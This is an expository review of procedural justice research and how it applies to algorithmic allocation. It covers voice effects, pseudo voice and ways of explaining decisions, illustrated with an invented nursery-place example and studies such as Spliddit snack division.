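# Procedural justice and the perceived legitimacy of algorithmic allocation

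## What procedural justice research measures

Procedural justice is the fairness of the way an authority reaches a decision, not of the result. Psychologists began to study it systematically in the 1970s, first in legal disputes and later in workplaces, because people seemed to care how a decision was made as well as what it gave them. The same concern now applies to algorithms, which governments and companies use to resettle refugees, rank job applicants, admit students and distribute donated food. It also arises when a company wants many people's views to determine how an AI system behaves and needs a method for combining those views into one policy. Studies often confuse whether people believe such procedures are fair with whether the procedures are fair.

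An invented example can illustrate most of the definitions. A city has 30 nursery places and 100 families who want one. An algorithm scores each family on income, the parents' working hours, the distance to the nursery and whether an older sibling already attends. The 30 families with the highest scores get places, and the other 70 get a letter of refusal.

### Four kinds of justice

Distributive justice is the fairness of who gets what, which here means whether the right 30 families got in. That depends on the norm applied. Colquitt (2012), in *Organizational Justice*, lists equity (reward in proportion to what each person puts in), equality and need as norms that people find fair in different settings. A city that allocates by need would favour poor families, while one that allocates by equality might draw lots. Procedural justice is the fairness of the scoring itself, including who chose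 the inputs and whether anyone can contest a score. Informational justice is the honesty and adequacy of the explanation in the letter. Interpersonal justice is the respect the city shows when it writes to a family or answers the phone.

Informational and interpersonal justice began as one idea. In 1986 the management researchers Robert Bies and Joseph Moag, studying recruitment, noticed that applicants judged how recruiters spoke to them separately from the procedure and the decision. Jerald Greenberg later split this idea into interpersonal justice, which concerns respect, and informational justice, which concerns truthfulness. In 2001 Colquitt tested the split by checking which survey answers rise and fall together. A model with four kinds of justice fitted the answers from two separate samples better than models with one, two or three.

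People's ratings of the different kinds of justice still overlap a good deal. In studies with Colquitt's scales, distributive and procedural ratings typically correlate at 0.5 to 0.6, and procedural and informational ratings at 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. One plausible reason, which *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) draws from earlier research on human decisions, is that a family needs an explanation before it can judge the procedure.

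Studies of algorithms use these terms less consistently. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 empirical studies and found that some computer scientists used "procedural fairness" to mean only the choice of inputs. A result about "procedural fairness" may therefore show whether people object to parental income as an input, but not what they think of explanations or appeals. In the same literature, "interpersonal fairness" can mean that an algorithm respects privacy rather than that it treats people courteously.

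### Leventhal's six criteria

The most widely used account of what makes a procedure fair comes from the social psychologist Gerald Leventhal, who in 1980 proposed six criteria for judging how an authority allocates rewards or resources. Bobocel and Gosse (2015) describe the criteria in detail in *Procedural Justice*.

| Criterion | What it requires | In the nursery case |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same procedure for all people and over time | Two families in identical circumstances get the same score, in March as in September |
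| Bias suppression | No self-interest or fixed preconceptions | The official who sets the weights has no child on the list |
| Accuracy | As much good information and informed opinion as possible | The city uses current working hours, not last year's tax return |
| Correctability | A way to change or reverse wrong decisions | A family whose older child the system missed can have its score recalculated |
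| Representativeness | Attention to the concerns of every affected group | The scoring makes sense for night-shift workers and for parents of disabled children |
| Ethicality | Fit with the moral values of the people concerned | The algorithm does not draw on medical records that parents never agreed to share |

The criteria can conflict. For example, allowing officials to raise a family's score for hardship that the form does not capture makes scoring more accurate but less consistent.

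Leventhal was mostly speculating, as Bobocel and Gosse point out, since hardly anyone had yet studied procedures for allocating rewards. When Greenberg later asked managers what had made their own performance evaluations fair or unfair, several answers matched Leventhal's criteria, such as consistent standards and the chance to appeal, but others, such as two-way communication, did not. Leventhal also expected the weight of each criterion to vary with the setting, and an early test supported this, though few researchers have followed it up. The great majority of experiments vary only voice, the chance to state one's views to the decision-maker, which most researchers classify under representativeness. Far fewer vary accuracy or consistency.

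### Fairness, trust, legitimacy and acceptance

When a mother's application fails, perceived fairness is her belief that the scoring was fair. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes trust as an attitude that involves vulnerability and rests on positive expectations. The mother trusts the city if she would let it decide her application next year, knowing that it could let her down but expecting that it won't. Perceived legitimacy is her belief that the city has the right to allocate the places and that people should follow its decision. Decision acceptance is her willingness to go along with this refusal.

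These can easily occur separately. She may think the formula is foolish but still believe that an elected council is entitled to use it, or she may accept the refusal only because her child would be too old for nursery by the time an appeal was decided.

Researchers nonetheless conflate these concepts. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) counts perceived legitimacy as one ingredient of procedural justice. A finding that procedural justice strengthens legitimacy would then be partly true by definition. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, studies of automated decisions often define trust incompletely or not at all. That may be one reason results conflict. Starke and colleagues report one study that found no correlation between perceived fairness and trust, and several others in which fairness raised trust.

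It matters a great deal which of the four a study measures. Folger and Konovsky (1989), in *Effects of Procedural and Distributive Justice on Reactions to Pay Raise Decisions*, surveyed 217 employees of an American factory about their latest raise. Views of the procedure did more to explain trust in the supervisor and commitment to the company, while views of the amount did more to explain satisfaction with pay. So procedure looks important or secondary depending on the question. (The employees answered everything in one sitting, so the survey cannot rule out that those who already trusted their supervisor rated the procedure more kindly.)

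A change in procedure can raise perceived fairness much more than it raises acceptance of the decision. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, asked Swedish adults to imagine a local decision on whether to ban religious symbols in schools. Perceived fairness was 0.285 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 when citizens decided by referendum than when expert administrators decided, but acceptance was only 0.097 higher. An increase from 0 to 1 in perceived fairness was associated with a 0.378 increase in acceptance, so the indirect effect through fairness was 0.285 × 0.378, or about 0.108. A very small negative direct effect reduced the total to 0.097. The evidence that fairness affects acceptance is also weaker than the evidence that procedure affects fairness, because an experimenter can randomly assign a procedure but not how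 fair it feels.

None of the four attitudes shows whether the procedure is actually fair. Suppose 60 of the 100 families live in the north of the city and 40 in the south, and the algorithm admits 18 from the north and 12 from the south. Each district has a 30 percent admission rate, which satisfies a formal criterion that computer scientists call demographic parity. Parents may still think the scoring is unjust, perhaps because nobody explained it or because they wrongly believe it uses their postcode. In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) propose a framework built around this gap and suggest that people judge a system by their own, often inaccurate, picture of how it works.

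People can also rate a procedure as fairer than it is. A city could hold courteous hearings, ignore everything it heard and still earn good ratings. Esaiasson and colleagues cite the legal scholar Robert MacCoun's warning that people's liking for fair procedures leaves them open to manipulation. They also note that the field's classic texts tend to call procedural justice "high" when people merely feel that it is. No single test shows whether a procedure is actually fair, since there are more than 20 formal definitions of fairness and many are incompatible. But some facts about a procedure are clear, such as whether the city used the formula it announced.

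### Individual decisions and policy decisions

An individual decision grants or refuses something to one person, while a policy decision binds everyone alike. In the nursery case, the refusal letter is an individual decision, and the council's earlier vote to adopt the scoring formula was a policy decision.

Procedural safeguards work differently for each kind of decision. A refused family can show that the city recorded its working hours incorrectly, and the correction may get it the place. When the council decides how much working hours should count, no one has a personal record to correct. The U.S. Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915). It held that when a rule applies to more than a few people, giving everyone a direct voice in its adoption is impracticable, and that the Constitution does not require it.

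Most procedural justice research concerns individual decisions, which Esaiasson and colleagues call implementation decisions. They advise caution in applying its results to policy, and this caution is directly relevant to attempts to let the public shape AI systems.

Such attempts need an aggregation rule, a fixed method such as majority voting or averaging that turns many people's reported preferences into one result. Say five parents report how many points out of 100 the nursery formula should give for low income, and they answer 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100. The mean is 40, and the median (the middle answer) is 30. If the last parent had answered 60, the mean would have dropped to 32 but the median would still have been 30. The same opinions can therefore produce different policies under different rules, and people may find the choice of rule itself fair or unfair.

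Suppose a developer asks 10,000 people whether its chatbot should give opinions on contested political questions, and follows the majority. The result is a policy decision because every user gets the same chatbot, including those who voted the other way. A setting that each user can change would fall outside the definition. Each person has very little influence, since one vote matters only when the rest are almost evenly split. If the developer instead averaged answers on a 100-point scale, everyone would have some influence, but a participant who moved from 40 to 100 would shift the mean by only 0.006 points.

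Participants in the chatbot poll also cannot see the effect of their own input. The chatbot would almost certainly have behaved the same way if a participant had answered differently or not taken part, so her own experience gives her almost no evidence that anyone counted her answer. The refused mother can at least compare her score with the facts of her life.

### How researchers find out

Interviews suit the early stage, when researchers do not yet know what people will object to. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, participants discussed Kiva, a website through which people lend small sums to borrowers. They repeatedly raised the issue of autonomy, such as whether Kiva should order the loans by time left to raise the money or let lenders sort them as they like. Twenty such interviews with nursery parents could reveal a grievance that researchers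 had not thought to include in any questionnaire, but could not show how many parents share it or whether removing its cause would change anyone's mind.

A vignette experiment gives people a short written scenario and varies its details at random. In the Swedish study of religious symbols, respondents first stated which outcome they wanted, then read who had decided and what the decision was. Each person read a randomly assigned version, so differences between the groups' answers come from the wording. The weakness is that respondents only imagine the outcome, and a parent may react differently to actually losing a nursery place.

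Conjoint experiments test many features at once. Respondents choose between two allocation systems whose features vary at random, such as who decides, whether families can appeal, and how often the system errs. From thousands of these choices, researchers can estimate how much a right of appeal raises a system's chance of being chosen and compare that with the effect of a lower error rate. The estimates depend on the features and levels tested. They also describe preferences between two systems, whereas a family usually encounters only one and doesn't get to choose it.

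In a laboratory experiment, people go through a procedure instead of reading about it. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who pioneered the field, simulated legal disputes and varied how much control the disputants had. Such experiments are good at isolating a cause, but the stakes are usually small, and participants have no past or future dealings with the authority.

In incentivised games, participants play for real money. An algorithm might divide a sum between players, who can then pay part of their own share to overturn the division. Researchers can see whether players who object to a division will pay to change it, but not whether they pay because they think it is unfair or because they are envious.

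Esaiasson and colleagues used a more realistic setting. They gave Swedish school classes the equivalent of about $290 each, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party, and randomly assigned each class a way of deciding. The decision was real, and the pupils remained classmates afterwards. But they randomised classes rather than individual pupils, so the 698 pupils formed 33 randomised units, split across several comparisons.

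Whatever the design, the result depends on the questions participants answer at the end. Esaiasson and colleagues measured acceptance with one item: "How willing are you to accept and comply with the decision?" Of the 39 studies of algorithms that Starke and colleagues reviewed, seven measured fairness with a single question and 16 adapted scales written for human decision-makers. None had its own validated scale, though newer work such as *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) separates views of the information, the procedure and the decision overall. At least 23 of the 39 studies took place in the United States. Acceptance has received little attention. In 2009, Esaiasson and colleagues went through 500 journal articles on procedural fairness and found 52 that experimentally varied the actual procedure. Only three of those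 looked specifically at whether people accepted the decision.

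## Giving people a say before the decision

People usually rate a procedure as fairer, and accept its result more readily, when they could state their views before the authority decided. Bobocel and Gosse describe this "voice effect" as very robust, and it often holds for people who dislike the result. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1970s about why it occurs, and the reason matters in practice. If the city in the nursery example added a comment box to its application form, the box might give parents some influence over their score, only make them feel respected, or annoy them because they suspect that no one reads it.

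### Influence or standing

Thibaut and Walker, who studied simulated legal disputes, distinguished control over the verdict from control over the evidence, which they called process control. In an American-style adversarial trial, the two sides present their own cases, while in a European-style inquisitorial trial, they give up much of that control to the court. Participants preferred the adversarial procedure and thought it fairer, even though it gave them no more control over the verdict, which a third party decided in both. In 1977, Folger renamed process control "voice" in a study of how rewards are allocated. Two years later, he and his colleagues called the extra satisfaction it produces the "fair process effect."

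Thibaut and Walker's explanation was instrumental, in that people want to speak because speaking may get them a better result. They took this from theories of social exchange, in which satisfaction depends mainly on results. On this account, a mother fills in the comment box because the city might learn that she works nights and raise her score.

Lind and Tyler thought that self-interest could not explain all the findings, so in 1988 they proposed the group-value account, which holds that people care about procedures because they learn from them where they stand in a group. An authority that asks for someone's opinion treats that person as a full member whose views deserve attention, and people value this treatment even if their opinion changes nothing. Some of the evidence came from a 1980 study by Tyler and Folger, which found that citizens were more satisfied with a police encounter when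 officers recognised their right to call on the police and to be taken seriously, whether or not they received a citation. Tyler later identified three things that people look for in an authority: neutrality, good intentions and respect for their status.

Lind and Tyler expected both motives to operate together, so evidence for one does not refute the other. But the two accounts make different predictions about a comment box that feeds an algorithm. If parents value having a say because it can influence the decision, they should value the box just as much when no human reads it, as long as the algorithm uses what they write. If they value having a say because it shows they have standing, they should value the box less when they think they are writing to a machine, unless they see it as a sign that the council cares what they think.

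### Speaking too late

One way to separate the two motives is to let people speak when it can no longer affect the decision. Lind, Kanfer and Earley's *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990) reported an experiment that did this with 179 students, who worked on a task towards a goal that the experimenter set. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some never. Within each of these groups, students received relevant information about the task, irrelevant information or none, which made a 3 by 3 design with about 20 students in each condition.

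The students who spoke before the goal was set rated the procedure as fairest, those who spoke afterwards rated it lower, and those who never spoke rated it lowest. Relevant information also raised the ratings. Neither influence over the goal nor standing fully explains the effect of speaking. If students had valued speaking only for its influence, speaking after the goal was set should have been no better than silence. If only standing mattered, the timing should have made little difference, since the experimenter had asked for an opinion either way.

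The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect of voice came from the students' sense of control. Perceived control accounted for only some of the rise in fairness, as one would expect from Lind and Tyler's idea that two motives operate side by side.

This is probably the best-known evidence that people value voice for its own sake, but it is not conclusive. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) point out in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* that people who speak after a decision often believe their words may still affect what happens to them. Some of the students who spoke late may have hoped the experimenter would relent. The control ratings should have picked up that hope, but a few questionnaire items measure a feeling imperfectly, and the influence of any hope they missed would be counted in the part of the effect that control seems not to explain.

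The effect of giving people a say early or late can also depend on how confident the leader seems. *When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening* reports two laboratory experiments that varied both. People given a say late felt more negative emotions and more desire to withdraw than people given a say early, but only when the leader was highly confident. The researchers had predicted this because they thought people care about influencing a decision mainly when a confident leader makes it. It is also possible that participants thought a hesitant leader was more likely to reconsider.

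An opportunity to speak can make a procedure seem fairer even to people who don't use it. *Action or opportunity* (Avery, 2000) reports a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates in which having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair students thought the procedure was, while actually speaking did not. One possible explanation is that the invitation itself conveys respect. Another is instrumental, since a student who is content with the likely decision loses nothing by staying quiet and may still like having the option.

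### Everyone expects to win

The instrumental account assumes that voice makes people expect a better result, a claim that researchers had hardly tested directly. Hildreth and colleagues tested it with a creativity contest. In their first study, 129 students had five minutes to list as many uses as they could for a cardboard box, knowing that the more creative half would win $5. Some then explained in writing why their ideas were better than other people's. The experimenter told the rest that participants normally did this but that they would write about their home town instead.

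Voice raised students' expectations of winning by roughly 0.6 of a standard deviation. Collectively, they were wrong to raise them, because half the students would win whatever anyone wrote. They seem to have overlooked that their rivals were making a case too. The same problem arises with scarce goods. If all 100 nursery families explain their circumstances to the city, many may become more hopeful, but there are still only 30 places.

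Students with voice rated the procedure's fairness at 6.88 on an eight-point scale, compared with 6.48 for those without it, but the correlation between expecting to win and thinking the procedure fair was only 0.035. So Thibaut and Walker were right that voice makes people optimistic, but apparently wrong that this optimism makes them consider the procedure fair.

In a second study, with 355 participants, Hildreth and colleagues looked for a better explanation. They added a measure of how valued the experiment made people feel, and a group who wrote about their home town and were never told they might have had the chance to argue their case.

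| Condition | Fairness of the procedure (1–8) | Feeling valued (1–8) |
|---|---|---|
| Made their case | 6.58 | 5.63 |
| Never heard of the possibility | 6.28 | 5.49 |
| Heard that they would not get the usual chance | 6.09 | 5.23 |

Feeling valued helped explain the gap in fairness between the first and third groups, but not between the first and second. The people who knew they were missing something felt least valued. Many experiments in this field compare people who are given a say with people who are openly refused one, so part of the benefit they measure may be the harm of the refusal.

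The evidence for the group-value account is also weaker than it looks. Feeling valued and perceived fairness correlated at 0.67, but participants reported both in the same sitting, so "I felt respected" and "I was treated fairly" may be two ways of expressing the same judgment.

People's reactions to having a say also depend on whether they expected one. In *The Consistency Rule and the Voice Effect*, Van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke (1996) led some participants to expect a say and others to expect none. Participants who expected a say, or had no particular expectation, thought it fairer to get one, but those who expected none thought it less fair to be given one. Leventhal's consistency criterion probably explains this, since an authority that departs from its announced procedure looks arbitrary even when the departure is generous. A city that opened a comment box halfway through the application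 period might have this problem, especially with families who had already applied.

### When money is at stake

In *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-Makers*, Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska measured how much of their own money people would give to the person who had decided their case, rather than using fairness ratings, which cost nothing to give.

One experiment put 264 participants, mostly students, into groups of three. In each group, two workers counted zeros on a computer screen and together earned 2,000 units of experimental currency, worth €10. One did 12 screens at a high piece rate and produced 1,800 units. The other did four screens at a low rate and produced 200. The third person, who received a fixed fee and so had no stake in the division, then had to divide the money fairly between the workers. That person could justify a split of 1,800 to 200 (by value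 produced), 1,500 to 500 (by screens completed) or equal shares.

In some groups, the harder-working player first told the decider what division would be fair, either as a number alone or with a message of up to 800 characters. In the other groups, this player said nothing. The harder-working player then unexpectedly received another 1,000 units and could give any part of them to the decider. These players did not yet know how the decider had split the money, so they stated how much they would give for each of the 21 possible divisions.

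Players without voice gave an average of 103 units. Those who had sent a number gave 210, and those who had also sent a message gave 181, so voice raised gifts by about 90 percent overall. Gifts did not differ significantly between the two forms of voice, which suggests, like Avery's result, that how much people say matters little. Average gifts were higher with voice for every division of the money. The difference was not statistically significant when the player received less than a quarter, but there was no sign that players who had spoken and lost badly punished the decider by giving less than players without voice.

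Players with voice ended the first two parts with about 1,880 units on average, against 2,144 for silent players, because deciders gave them less and they then gave more of it away. They still rated the division as fairer. Voice made these people kinder to an authority that had treated them less generously, which is the danger MacCoun described in his warning about manipulation.

Kleine and colleagues also tested whether voice makes people more generous in general. In two further groups, players could give the extra money to a charity instead of the decider. They gave almost the same amount with voice (197 units) as without it (184), so the added generosity in the main experiment seems to have been directed at the person who listened.

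The whole effect came from women, whose gifts rose from 107 units to 282 or 232, while men gave just over 100 in every condition. The researchers had not predicted this difference, and it may not recur, because each condition had only about 16 women and 13 men in the speaking role. Fairness ratings rose with voice in the main experiment, though not always significantly. They showed no significant difference in the charity version, even though the procedure up to the ratings was identical.

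Unlike in the creativity contest, players with voice in this experiment did not expect a better outcome. If anything, they expected slightly less money, even though they felt that they had much more influence over the decision (about 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, against 1.9 for players without voice). Perhaps this is because the experimenters asked them to suggest a fair division, not to argue that they deserved to win. If so, a comment box labelled "Tell us about your circumstances" may raise fewer false hopes than one labelled "Tell us why your child should have a place".

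Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Shortly after a disappointing wage rise, an employer of Indian garment workers invited a random selection of them to answer a survey about their jobs, supervisors and working conditions. Many used it to complain, and more than half gave a negative answer to at least one of six statements about the workplace. The chance to speak reduced turnover by 2 percentage points, or 22 percent. Because the workers had real jobs to lose, this is stronger evidence about behaviour than any of the laboratory results. It can't show, however, whether they stayed because they felt respected or hoped the employer would act on their complaints.

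### When voice backfires

Folger, who coined the term "voice" for having a say in a decision, also found that people who speak and then get a bad result can resent it more than people who were never asked. He and his colleagues called this the frustration effect. Lind and Tyler thought such cases were rare, but they do occur in experiments where the decision-maker has something to gain.

The clearest examples that Kleine and colleagues cite come from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In a 2012 experiment by Ong, Riyanto and Sheffrin, players who first stated their views to the proposer held out for more money than players who stated them to the experimenter, who had no say in the offer. Corgnet and Hernán-González (2013) found that workers who made suggestions to a self-interested principal rewarded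 or punished the principal depending on whether the principal followed the suggestions. People seem to take a low offer as a snub when it comes from someone who heard their views and then keeps the money, and to give more benefit of the doubt to a decision-maker with no stake in the outcome.

Folger's (1987) account of resentment in *Distributive and Procedural Justice in the Workplace* helps to explain the pattern. He argues that people resent a result most when they can easily imagine a better one and someone's improper conduct prevented it. In an experiment he and his colleagues ran, participants lost a reward after an unjustified change to the scoring of a contest. Those who learned that they would have won under the proper scoring were much more resentful than those who learned that they would have lost anyway, so an unfair procedure alone was not enough to produce the strongest resentment.

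Voice can give people both a clear idea of a better result and someone to blame for not getting it. A father who has explained his night shifts to the city has a better result in mind because he has just described it. If he suspects that no one read his explanation, he also has someone to blame. If he believes that the city read it and still ranked other families higher, he is disappointed but has less reason to feel wronged. Folger did not test voice in that experiment, so this extends his theory, but it would explain why voice helps many people who lose and angers others.

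Organisational researchers call it pseudo voice when a manager invites opinions without intending to consider them. Examples include a suggestion box that management never opens and a consultation that begins after managers have decided. *Feeling heard*, a 2023 paper, notes that people can experience voice without believing they influenced the decision, as long as they feel that the decision-maker considered their views.

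The main quantitative evidence comes from a survey of 137 employees at a Dutch healthcare organisation. They rated how much opportunity they had to influence decisions, how much their manager disregarded their input, how often they spoke up, and how much conflict there was in their team. Employees with more opportunity spoke up more, but this link was weaker among those who felt more disregarded. Those who spoke up less also reported more conflict with colleagues. The researchers concluded that pseudo voice makes employees speak up less and increases conflict between them.

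The figures support the milder conclusion that perceived disregard removed much of the benefit of voice without turning it into harm. At an average level of disregard, each extra point of opportunity on a seven-point scale went with 0.30 points more speaking up, and each extra point of disregard reduced that slope by 0.21. If the researchers measured each rating from its average, as is usual, the slope for an employee one standard deviation (0.76 points) above average in disregard was about 0.30 − 0.21 × 0.76 = 0.14. Few of these employees felt ignored, since the average rating for disregard was only 2.08 out of 7. A survey at one moment also cannot show the direction of cause, because people may keep quiet in teams that already quarrel.

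The researchers also surveyed 14 of the organisation's managers, who admitted to more disregard (2.50) than the employees perceived. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that people can think well of a consultation that disregards their input more than they realise. People can also wrongly suspect a sham when the authority did listen, particularly if no one tells them what happened to their input. The researchers expected deception to work in one-off decisions but fail in repeated ones, as people notice that their input never has any effect. That is plausible, but a one-time survey could not test it.

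### Conditions for a useful say

Together, these experiments suggest that voice helps most when people speak before the decision, to someone who has no personal stake in it and who they believe will consider what they say. Voice is most likely to do harm when it raises hopes and the decision-maker then appears self-interested or seems never to have listened. How long people get to speak matters much less. Refusing people a say they consider normal does harm, but giving one to people who expected none can also do harm.

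Fair procedures probably matter more when people compete for scarce goods. *Voiceless* (Forrest, 2002) found, in an experiment with small groups, that they mattered more when members had conflicting interests than when they merely disagreed about the right answer. Excluding someone also lowered the satisfaction of members who only watched it happen. Families who got a nursery place might therefore think less of the city if they heard that it had ignored a neighbour's explanation.

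Almost all of this research used human decision-makers, and an algorithm makes it harder to ensure that people's views are considered. A manager who asks for opinions might be swayed by them. But a paragraph about night shifts cannot affect the nursery formula's score unless someone turns it into a number or has the power to adjust the score. If the city adds a comment box without arranging for either, the form offers pseudo voice, even if the city meant the invitation sincerely.

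The city could avoid this by asking only for information that can change a score, or by consulting parents about the formula while the council is still choosing the weights. Consultation would let night-shift workers argue that their hours should count for more, but each parent has far less influence over a policy decision than over their own score.

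## Explaining the rule and the result

Research on human decisions suggests that a city that refuses 70 of 100 families should seem fairer to them if it tells them more about how it decided. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain et al., 2019) cites studies in which employees thought layoffs were fairer when managers explained how they had made the decisions, and performance reviews were fairer when managers made the rules clear. Lawmakers have applied the same idea to decisions made by computers. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of certain automated decisions, and American law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse a loan.

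In experiments with algorithms, however, explanations have sometimes made people think better of a decision, sometimes made no difference and sometimes made people think worse of it. One difficulty is that researchers use the word "explanation" for several different things.

### Three kinds of disclosure

The city could publish its rule by listing the inputs to the nursery formula and the weight of each. A family could then check whether the formula uses anything it shouldn't, such as a postcode, and could work out what its score should be. But the family could not tell whether the city had entered their details correctly.

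The city could also explain why it chose that rule, including why income counts for more than working hours and which alternatives the council rejected. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) calls this a justification, meaning an account of the norms and values behind a system. It argues that computer scientists have mostly explained how systems work and neglected what they are for. With a justification, parents can check whether the rule fits its purpose. If the council says it wants to help parents into work, but the formula gives no points to those looking for a job, parents have grounds to complain even if every score is calculated correctly.

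Finally, the city could explain one family's result. It might send a letter telling the family that they scored 58, that the lowest successful score was 61, and that its records list the mother as working 20 hours a week. If she works 32, she can spot the mistake and knows what to appeal. But the letter won't show her whether the city treated other families the same way.

A policy decision, such as the one in the chatbot poll, produces no individual results to explain. The developer can publish the totals, its aggregation rule and its reasons for using that rule.

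Most experiments test the effect of publishing the rule, explaining the result, or a mixture of the two. None of the experiments below isolates the effect of justifying the choice of rule, so there is little evidence on whether doing so makes people more accepting.

### What people learn from seeing everyone's wishes

Lee and her colleagues became interested in explanation when an American city office asked them for a tool that non-profit organisations could use to share donated food. They tested their ideas on a smaller problem, in which 71 people in 23 groups of two to seven divided snacks and drinks worth $1 to $5 each, which they kept. Each person privately entered points on Spliddit, a free website that divides goods by algorithm, to show how much they wanted each item. Spliddit then searched for the division with the highest product of everyone's point totals. Multiplying the totals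 protects people from getting almost nothing, because one very small total makes the whole product small.

Participants first saw who had received what and rated how fair it was. They then saw a diagram of how the algorithm works and what it guarantees, followed by a table of each person's points and items, and rated fairness again. In the last stage, each participant could try out other divisions on screen before the group discussed the result and decided whether to change it. Participants then rated fairness a third time, and the researchers interviewed them individually.

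An invented example shows how such a table can change people's minds in either direction. Three people each divide 100 points among four items, and bold type marks what each person receives.

| | Chocolate | Crisps | Drink | Nuts | Points received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | **60** | 20 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Ben | 30 | 5 | **35** | **30** | 65 |
| Carl | 50 | **30** | 10 | 10 | 30 |

The product is 60 × 65 × 30 = 117,000, and no other division gives a higher one. Before seeing the table, Ana might feel sorry for Ben, because she wouldn't much want the drink or the nuts herself. The table shows her that he did want them, so she thinks the result is fairer. Carl might be content with the crisps, his second choice, until he sees that he got 30 points and the others got 60 and 65.

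The algorithm's guarantees may not console Carl. In groups of three or more, Spliddit guarantees each person at least three-quarters of what they could secure by dividing the goods into one bundle per person and choosing last. Carl could secure only 20 points that way, so he is guaranteed 15 and his 30 is well above that. But if Ben's nuts went to Carl, the totals would be 60, 35 and 40. The division would be more equal and the lowest total would rise from 30 to 35, although the product of the totals would fall to 84,000. Carl may also notice that he would have won the chocolate if he had put 90 points on it and 10 on the crisps.

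Lee and colleagues heard versions of all these reactions. One woman had received more items than she expected and wondered whether the other participant "gave it all to me because I was a woman?" The table showed her that he had only wanted certain things. Another had been fairly satisfied until she saw that her total was much lower than other people's. One man accepted the algorithm's standard when he read about it, and objected only when he saw how uneven a division it could produce. In the interviews, participants said that the diagram alone did not make them trust the algorithm or see the results as fair. That is a reason to doubt that publishing a rule will settle much by itself, since people may not know what they think of a principle until they see what it does. (The researchers took no ratings between the diagram and the table, so the evidence on the diagram comes only from interviews.)

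### Letting people adjust the result

The researchers sorted participants by their first rating and followed each group through the later stages.

| Average rating (1–7) | After the result | After the explanation | After the chance to adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share, people who first thought it fair (44) | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| Own share, people who first thought it less fair (27) | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
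| Group's result, people who first thought it fair (28) | 6.36 | 6.14 | 6.36 |
| Group's result, people who first thought it less fair (43) | 3.77 | 4.32 | 5.63 |

The explanation seems to have lowered satisfaction among people who were satisfied at first and raised it among those who were not. Some of this would have happened without the explanation, because people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more ordinary one the next time. When people are grouped by their first rating, the groups' averages therefore move towards the middle even if nobody has changed their mind.

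Averages for all 71 participants avoid this problem. The average rating of people's own share fell from 5.38 to 5.19 after the explanation, then rose to 6.00 after the chance to adjust. The average rating of the group's result rose from 4.79 to 5.04 after the explanation, then to 5.92 after the chance to adjust. The explanation changed both ratings very little, while the chance to adjust raised both by more than 0.8 points.

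Only five of the 23 groups (22 percent) changed the division. Some participants said they had tried and failed to find a better one, which convinced them that the algorithm's was about as good as they could get. Others valued the conversation. One learned that another participant wanted an item for a flight, and thought she should have it because she had "a real reason". Another did not get what she most wanted but appreciated that someone had offered her two other items, even though she didn't want them.

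The experiment can't show how much of the rise came from control over the result and how much from talking about it, because every group did both, always at the end, and no group answered the surveys without the explanation or the adjustment. Only a few dollars' worth of snacks were at stake. Participants also judged whether the shares were fair, not whether the procedure was, so the experiment mainly shows that changing a procedure can change people's views of distributive justice.

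The table also had effects the researchers had not wanted. In one group, a participant offered an item to someone who valued it more and was happy to take it. A third member pointed out that the giver's total would fall, and the group dropped the idea. Another participant disliked her share but found it hard to complain because everyone could see that it was her second choice.

Some participants also stopped holding the algorithm responsible for bad results once they saw their own numbers in the table, and blamed themselves or each other instead. One said, "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault." This blame may make people more accepting, but it is only partly justified. With the same points, Carl would have received the nuts as well as the crisps under a rule that made the smallest total as large as possible, so his poor result comes from Spliddit's rule as much as from his own answers.

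### Four ways to explain a refusal

A table of everyone's inputs suits a few people sharing snacks, but a city cannot show 100 families one another's incomes. It has to explain each refusal mostly in terms of that family's own case. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* reports a comparison of four ways to do this. For the nursery, they might look like this:

- **Input influence:** "Your income added 20 points to your score and your distance from the nursery took off 5."
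- **Sensitivity:** "If you had worked six more hours a week, you would have got a place."
- **Case-based:** "Your application closely resembles one from last year, and that family did not take up its place."
- **Demographic:** "Of families in your income group, 31 percent got a place."

The researchers wrote stories in which a computer refused someone a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, froze their bank account, or moved them off an overbooked flight. They first discussed these cases with 19 people in a laboratory. Some participants objected to any judgment about one person based on statistics about others. Several liked sensitivity explanations because they showed the person what to do differently, but thought an outcome was undeserved if the person could not realistically have acted otherwise.

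The researchers then ran two online experiments. In one, 325 people read 12 cases each and saw either a single style of explanation throughout or none. The style made almost no difference to how fair or deserved they thought the decisions were. In the other, 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same refused applicant. The style did affect their judgments, and case-based explanations did worst, especially compared with sensitivity explanations.

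*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* suggests that people who see the same style repeatedly stop noticing it and concentrate on the facts of the case, while people who see several can compare them. A refused family gets only one letter, so the first experiment is closer to its situation, although someone who applies to several lenders might well compare. The statistical tests appear to compare the four styles only with one another, so they suggest that the choice of style matters little, but not that a family would be just as happy with no explanation.

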